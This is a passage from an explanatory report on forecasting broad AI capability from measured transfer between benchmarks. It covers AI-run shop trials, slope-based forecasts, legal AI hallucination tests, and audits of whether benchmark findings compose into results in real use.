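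| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000 | About $1,000 a year earlier; over $60,000 for a good human, by its creators' estimate |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of simulated office work | Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks | None reported |
| Café in Stockholm | Manages a real café and its staff | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Most new cafés run by people also close |
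| Shop in San Francisco | Manages a real shop | Balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | None reported |

The café's AI manager got an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it missed deadlines for ordering food and bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The shop's manager handled daily operations reasonably well but did almost no long-term planning.

AI has improved on both clean and messy work, but Wiblin points out that nobody can say which has improved faster. A rise from 40% to over 95% in a comparison with professionals is not on the same scale as a tenfold increase in a vending machine's takings. AI systems also graded the recent GDPval answers, while people graded the original ones. Kapoor and colleagues face the same problem, because they can't show that the chasm is growing without a common scale.

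He lists four uncertainties that keep long timelines possible. One is whether automated research would soon run short of computing power. The other three concern transfer: how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current methods can teach it abilities such as learning from few examples, and how far training on checkable tasks improves other work. He thinks that outsiders know almost nothing about the last question, and that AI companies may know more from their own experiments. The experiments on small open models partly answer it, but he is right about the largest models.

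Wiblin would change his mind and conclude that AI was close to doing whole jobs if the AI-run shops began to make a profit in competition with human managers. A profit would be most informative if the developer had not trained the model to run shops, since it would then suggest that training on checkable tasks had transferred to messy work. If the developer had trained it to run shops, a profit would show only that companies can teach messy work directly. Evidence would also need to come from many shops, because one might succeed due to its location or the novelty of an AI manager.

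Messy work may be too broad a category. Running a café involves slow feedback, unclear goals, negotiations with suppliers and many things to remember, and an AI system could improve at handling some of these well before others. If so, a single measure of the gap between clean and messy work would be about as misleading as a single category for all knowledge questions was in the training experiments. Wiblin could reply that an employer needs all these abilities at once, and that a business fails if any one is missing. That is a good reason to watch the shops' accounts, although they would not show which ability had failed to transfer.

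His own forecast reflects the uncertainty. He finds fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he also sees a real chance that the transition will last until the mid-2030s. In July he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. In November Lee reported that the leading models had solved some of the field's hardest problems that year. By Wiblin's reasoning, this should change the forecast little, because he had already decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to look for evidence in places like the café.

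## How can a forecast of broad capability be built on measured transfer?

Most forecasts of general AI join a carefully measured trend in one field to a guess about how far progress will spread. For some fields researchers have measured the spread, so a forecaster can use their results instead of guessing. This takes seven steps:

1. State the claim, including the system, the source, the target, the conditions and the date.
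2. Decide whether the claim needs a transfer gain or a transfer slope.
3. Gather measured cases that resemble the claim.
4. Allow for saturation and range restriction.
5. Estimate the step from test scores to results in use separately.
6. Give an interval around the forecast.
7. Score the method on domains and dates that played no part in building it.

### Stating the claim and choosing cases

Nobody can score a forecast such as "AI will be good at law by 2028", because it doesn't specify a system, test or standard. A usable version might be "In December 2027, the model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index will correctly answer at least 80% of 200 unpublished questions on Ontario employment law." The forecaster should also state whether the model can search a legal database and how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) it may use on each question.

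The same model can fail a test with a small token budget and pass it with a large one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the score.

The claim should also include a definition of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Evaluators usually treat capability as the share of questions a model gets right. Under theories like the one behind Epoch's index, it also depends on how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, so two models with equal shares of right answers can receive different ratings.

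A forecaster needs a transfer gain to predict whether a general model will beat a purpose-built one in a new field, and a slope to predict what next year's better model will add.

Good reference cases resemble the target in their data, the tools they require and how much the model is adapted. They also come from a single study that treated every model the same way. The source benchmark should be close to the target. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a network's scores on other practical image tasks often predicted its score on a given task better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

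The forecaster should also check that the target leaves room for improvement. They should compare slopes instead of correlations, because range restriction can weaken a correlation without changing the slope.

### Forecasting from six slopes

Fang and colleagues' six practical tasks are enough to try the method. Suppose a new network scores 10 points higher on ImageNet than an old one, and a forecaster has to predict its gain on one of the tasks, knowing the slopes for the other five. The table compares three rules. The first assumes that each point gained on ImageNet adds a point on the task, the second uses the median of the other five slopes, and the third predicts no change. The gain implied by the task's own measured slope stands in for the true gain.

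| Task left out | Gain by its own slope | Forecast from the other five | Error, one-for-one | Error, median of five | Error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Blindness risk | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cassava disease | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Camera traps | 1.1 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
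| Proteins | 2.9 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Average | | | 9.2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Measuring transfer on other tasks removes more than 90% of the error that comes from assuming one-for-one spillover. But the median of those tasks does no better than predicting no change. Predicting no change is ahead by 0.05 points, a difference that means little and reverses under squared error, which gives large misses more weight (the typical error is then 1.20 for the median and 1.29 for no change). A forecaster should therefore choose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

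Both rules fail on the protein task, where the median misses 2.7 of the 2.9 points. Nothing in the other five slopes suggests that proteins would be different. Adjusting for distance from ImageNet would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, because the protein images are the furthest from it. The averages also combine points on four different measures, and a point of AUC on melanoma may matter more or less to a user than a point of macro-F1 on proteins.

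The same six slopes can test a claim about breadth, such as that a 10-point ImageNet gain will add at least one point on most practical image tasks. Two of the six tasks, camera traps and proteins, meet that threshold. If the six were a random sample of practical image tasks, the 95% range for the share that meet it would run from about 10% to 70%, which is too wide to tell whether most do. Narrowing the range to 10 points either side would take roughly 90 tasks.

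For an interval, the simplest choice is the range of past cases. If the new case is like a random draw from the same pool, then

chance that the new case falls within the range = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of past cases. With six slopes, the chance that a seventh task's gain falls between 0 and 2.9 points is 5/7, or 71%. A 90% interval built this way needs 19 cases, more than most transfer studies supply. The formula also ignores the uncertainty in each slope, which is large for proteins, where the fitted line allows anything from a 3.8-point loss to a 9.5-point gain.

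Predictions of language model performance can also miss badly on a few targets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses results from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from one reasoning benchmark. For each task, Kearns fitted three prediction methods to part of the scores and tested them on the rest. Two methods used the models' results on the other 18 tasks, and the third used only model size. All three predicted the held-out scores less accurately than the scores they were fitted to. Even with the best method, two tasks, "temporal sequences" and "web of lies", accounted for about half of the total squared error. The best method's lead over the second-best was well within what chance could produce.

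### What a test of the target adds

Forecasting the next model's score with any of the three rules requires testing the target at least once. Even the rule that predicts no change needs the current score on the target.

Testing several models on the target is better still, because it gives the target's own slope. Fang and colleagues recalculated their slopes after adding two stronger networks, and all six rose. Each task's own earlier slope forecasts the gains implied by the new slopes with an average error of 0.63 points, compared with 1.25 for the median of the other five earlier slopes and 1.43 for assuming no gain. This comparison favours the task's own slope, since the new slopes include the original 14 networks, but it suggests that one slope measured on the target can give a better forecast than five measured on other tasks.

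Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested something similar for language models. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a program, BenchPress, to predict the missing ones. For each of 27 models, they gave the program only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores, then used it to predict the new model's other scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

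Part of that improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are already known, the median error over all 25 is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The method also works only for benchmarks that at least eight models have taken. It can save a developer from running every test on a new model, but it can't forecast performance in maritime law until several models have been tested on it.

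A small test of the target is also imprecise. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points. That may be precise enough to decide whether a firm should try the model, but a gain of half a point, like the one forecast for melanoma, would be too small to detect.

### From test scores to use

Few people have measured how test scores relate to results in use, and Gevers and Daelemans call the relation between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness relatively unmapped. The radiology reviews and METR's study of code maintainers provide estimates of how much to discount test scores in two fields. In other fields, forecasters often rely on argument instead of measurement, as sellers of legal research software did.

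LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell legal databases, and in 2023 and 2024 both added AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. These tools search the database, then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find. The companies reasoned that answers drawn from trusted documents would not contain made-up information, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

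*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the tools on 202 legal questions, registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't be picked to suit the results. An answer counted as a hallucination if it said something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Every tool hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. All the tools still erred less often than GPT-4 without a database.

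Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI had nearly the same overall error rate, but Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to 18% of the questions and Ask Practical Law AI to 62%. Excluding those answers, Lexis+ AI was wrong about 21% of the time and Ask Practical Law AI about 45%.

The advertisement and the test also covered different outcomes. An answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what it held. LexisNexis later said it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucination, not that its answers were perfect.

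These results are from spring 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of AI products with lawyers on 210 research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that accuracy made up half of the score and the quality of the cited sources another 40%. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025), every product beat the lawyers, and ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialist tools. The market leaders did not take part, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

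### Why two sound findings may not join

Forecasts often chain several findings together, such as one linking a benchmark to draft quality and another linking draft quality to final work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the legal tools to illustrate that such a chain may fail even when each finding is well supported.

He proposes an audit that begins by describing both ends of each link in five fields. A benchmark and a law firm's use of a product built on the same model might look like this:

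| Field | Benchmark | Use in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a language model | The model, a database, a set of prompts and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | New questions written under the same rules | Two kinds of request from the firm's own log |
| Conditions | Fixed prompt and scoring program | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Serious defect in the final memo |
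| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

Calling both columns "legal work" hides that they differ in every field, and each difference needs its own evidence. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of invented citations. Suppose the product fails to find a decisive case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. Both findings would still be true, but a fifth of the final memos would be seriously defective, because neither study tested for missing cases.

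A chain can fail even when all five fields match. The correct calculation is

P(final result | benchmark score) = Σ P(final result | draft result, benchmark score) × P(draft result | benchmark score)

where the sum runs over the possible draft results. A study of lawyers' reviews usually supplies an average catch rate, which ignores the benchmark score. Suppose a low-scoring system leaves defects in 40 of every 100 drafts, nearly all of them invented citations, and reviewers catch 98% of those. A high-scoring system leaves defects in only 10, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 58%. Overall, reviewers catch 45 defects in 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to the better system predicts one bad memo per hundred, but the true number is 4.2. The weaker system ends up with only 0.8.

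A forecaster who multiplies a transfer slope by an average discount for use also assumes that the discount is the same for every model. It may differ, because a better model's mistakes can be rarer but harder to spot. Reynolds also asks the forecaster to carry the uncertainty of each link into the next and to check whether the links share data or related models, since two findings about the same model family are not independent.

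An average can also hide detail that matters for the next step. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. This typically changed the score on an individual question by 6.8 points out of 100 but the average score by only 0.7, because gains and losses cancelled out. A firm that received only the average couldn't tell whether scores had fallen on its own kind of question.

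Reynolds then works through an example audit with invented results. An Ontario law firm wants a tool to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice a dismissed employee should get. It tests the tool on 200 past requests of each kind, after two lawyers have independently listed the cases each memo must cite. A lawyer reviews every draft. The firm approves a use only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no final memo contains an untraceable citation.

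On termination clauses, one of 200 final memos is defective. This puts the upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35%, so the firm can approve that use. When the researchers plant irrelevant cases among the search results, two memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, which leaves the approval decision open. On notice periods, 18 memos are defective and two untraceable citations remain, so the firm rejects that use.

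The firm doesn't use the benchmark score in these decisions. It tested one product, whose score is the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos failed. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the firm replaces the link from the benchmark. To learn whether the benchmark predicts defects, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests, just as estimating a transfer slope requires scores from many models.

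The audit is more useful for finding gaps than for filling them. Anyone can compare the five fields, but it takes knowledge of the work to spot that reviewers miss one kind of error more than another. Reynolds also acknowledges that an evaluator can make a failed claim pass by narrowing it. He hasn't tested whether people who use the audit make better decisions.

### What to hold out when scoring the method

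The cases held out for testing have to match the claim. Even a thousand answers from one model, for example, are evidence about only that model. Reynolds recommends leaving out whole families of questions to support a claim about new questions, whole families of models for a claim about new systems, and later periods for a claim about the future.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) collected scores for 34 models from 10 companies. It predicted each company's results on graduate-level science questions from that company's programming scores, using a line fitted to the other nine companies' models. Excluding the company's own models guards against a method looking accurate only because it was fitted to a close relative of the model being predicted.

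*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging benchmarks by how well their rankings of AI agents match later rankings on tests the agents have not yet taken. The paper does not test this method, but it would help forecasters choose which benchmarks to use as sources.

### Do past measurements understate newer systems?

The forecast could be wrong even if all the calculations so far are right, because the six slopes describe image networks released between 2012 and 2022, mostly pretrained on ImageNet. Newer systems learn from far broader data, and many tests allow them too few tokens to show what they can do. Fang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Adding two stronger networks raised all six slopes, and CLIP's broader data improved an old network's protein score even though its ImageNet score fell.

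The rise was modest, however. With the higher slopes, assuming one-for-one spillover still misses by 8.6 points on average. The slopes may have risen further since, and the way to find out is to forecast the trend in transfer itself:

forecast gain = (latest slope + yearly change in slope × years ahead) × expected source gain

If the slope on a target was 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in three successive years, extending the trend gives 0.25 for next year, so a 10-point gain on the source should bring a 2.5-point gain on the target. Using the average of the three past slopes would give a gain of only 1.5 points, which is the kind of underestimate the critic means.

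Some evidence suggests that following a trend works better than averaging past scores. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 open language models on 12 sets of dated questions and predicted each model's score on the next period's questions. Compared with averaging all past scores, using only the latest score cut the average error by about a third for yearly data and a fifth for monthly data. With monthly data, every method that modelled the trend did better still. The models stayed the same while the questions got newer, so the result supports forecasting from trends but doesn't show that transfer improves from one generation of models to the next.

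Nobody can yet apply the formula to broad capability, because it needs measurements that few groups collect. Researchers would have to test successive generations of models on the same targets, with the same adaptation and token budget. The targets would have to stay private, so that developers couldn't train on them, and be hard enough that scores could still rise. Thomas and colleagues fitted trends only where they had at least five consecutive years or 12 consecutive months of results.

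The questions also have to stay comparable. Thomas and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer questions about scientific citations and better on newer questions about the news. A study that writes fresh questions every year should therefore also test some older models on them, to separate changes in the models from changes in the questions.

Many models would also have to be tested. On the camera-trap task, the slope estimated from 14 networks had an uncertainty of ±0.40. With two generations of 14 networks each and the same scatter, the slope would have to change by about 0.5 for the difference to be detectable. Detecting a change half that size would take four times as many networks, or networks with ImageNet scores twice as spread out.

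Even a well-measured trend can break, as the trend in transcript-based predictions did when reasoning models arrived. A forecaster can account for that risk by giving it a probability. Suppose the trend predicts that a 10-point gain in the source domain will bring a 0.2-point gain on some target, but there is a 10% chance that a new kind of system will transfer the gain in full. The mean forecast is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.2 points, while the median stays at 0.2. Someone who thinks a break is more likely can argue for a larger probability, and the forecaster can compare both forecasts with the results once the new systems have been tested.
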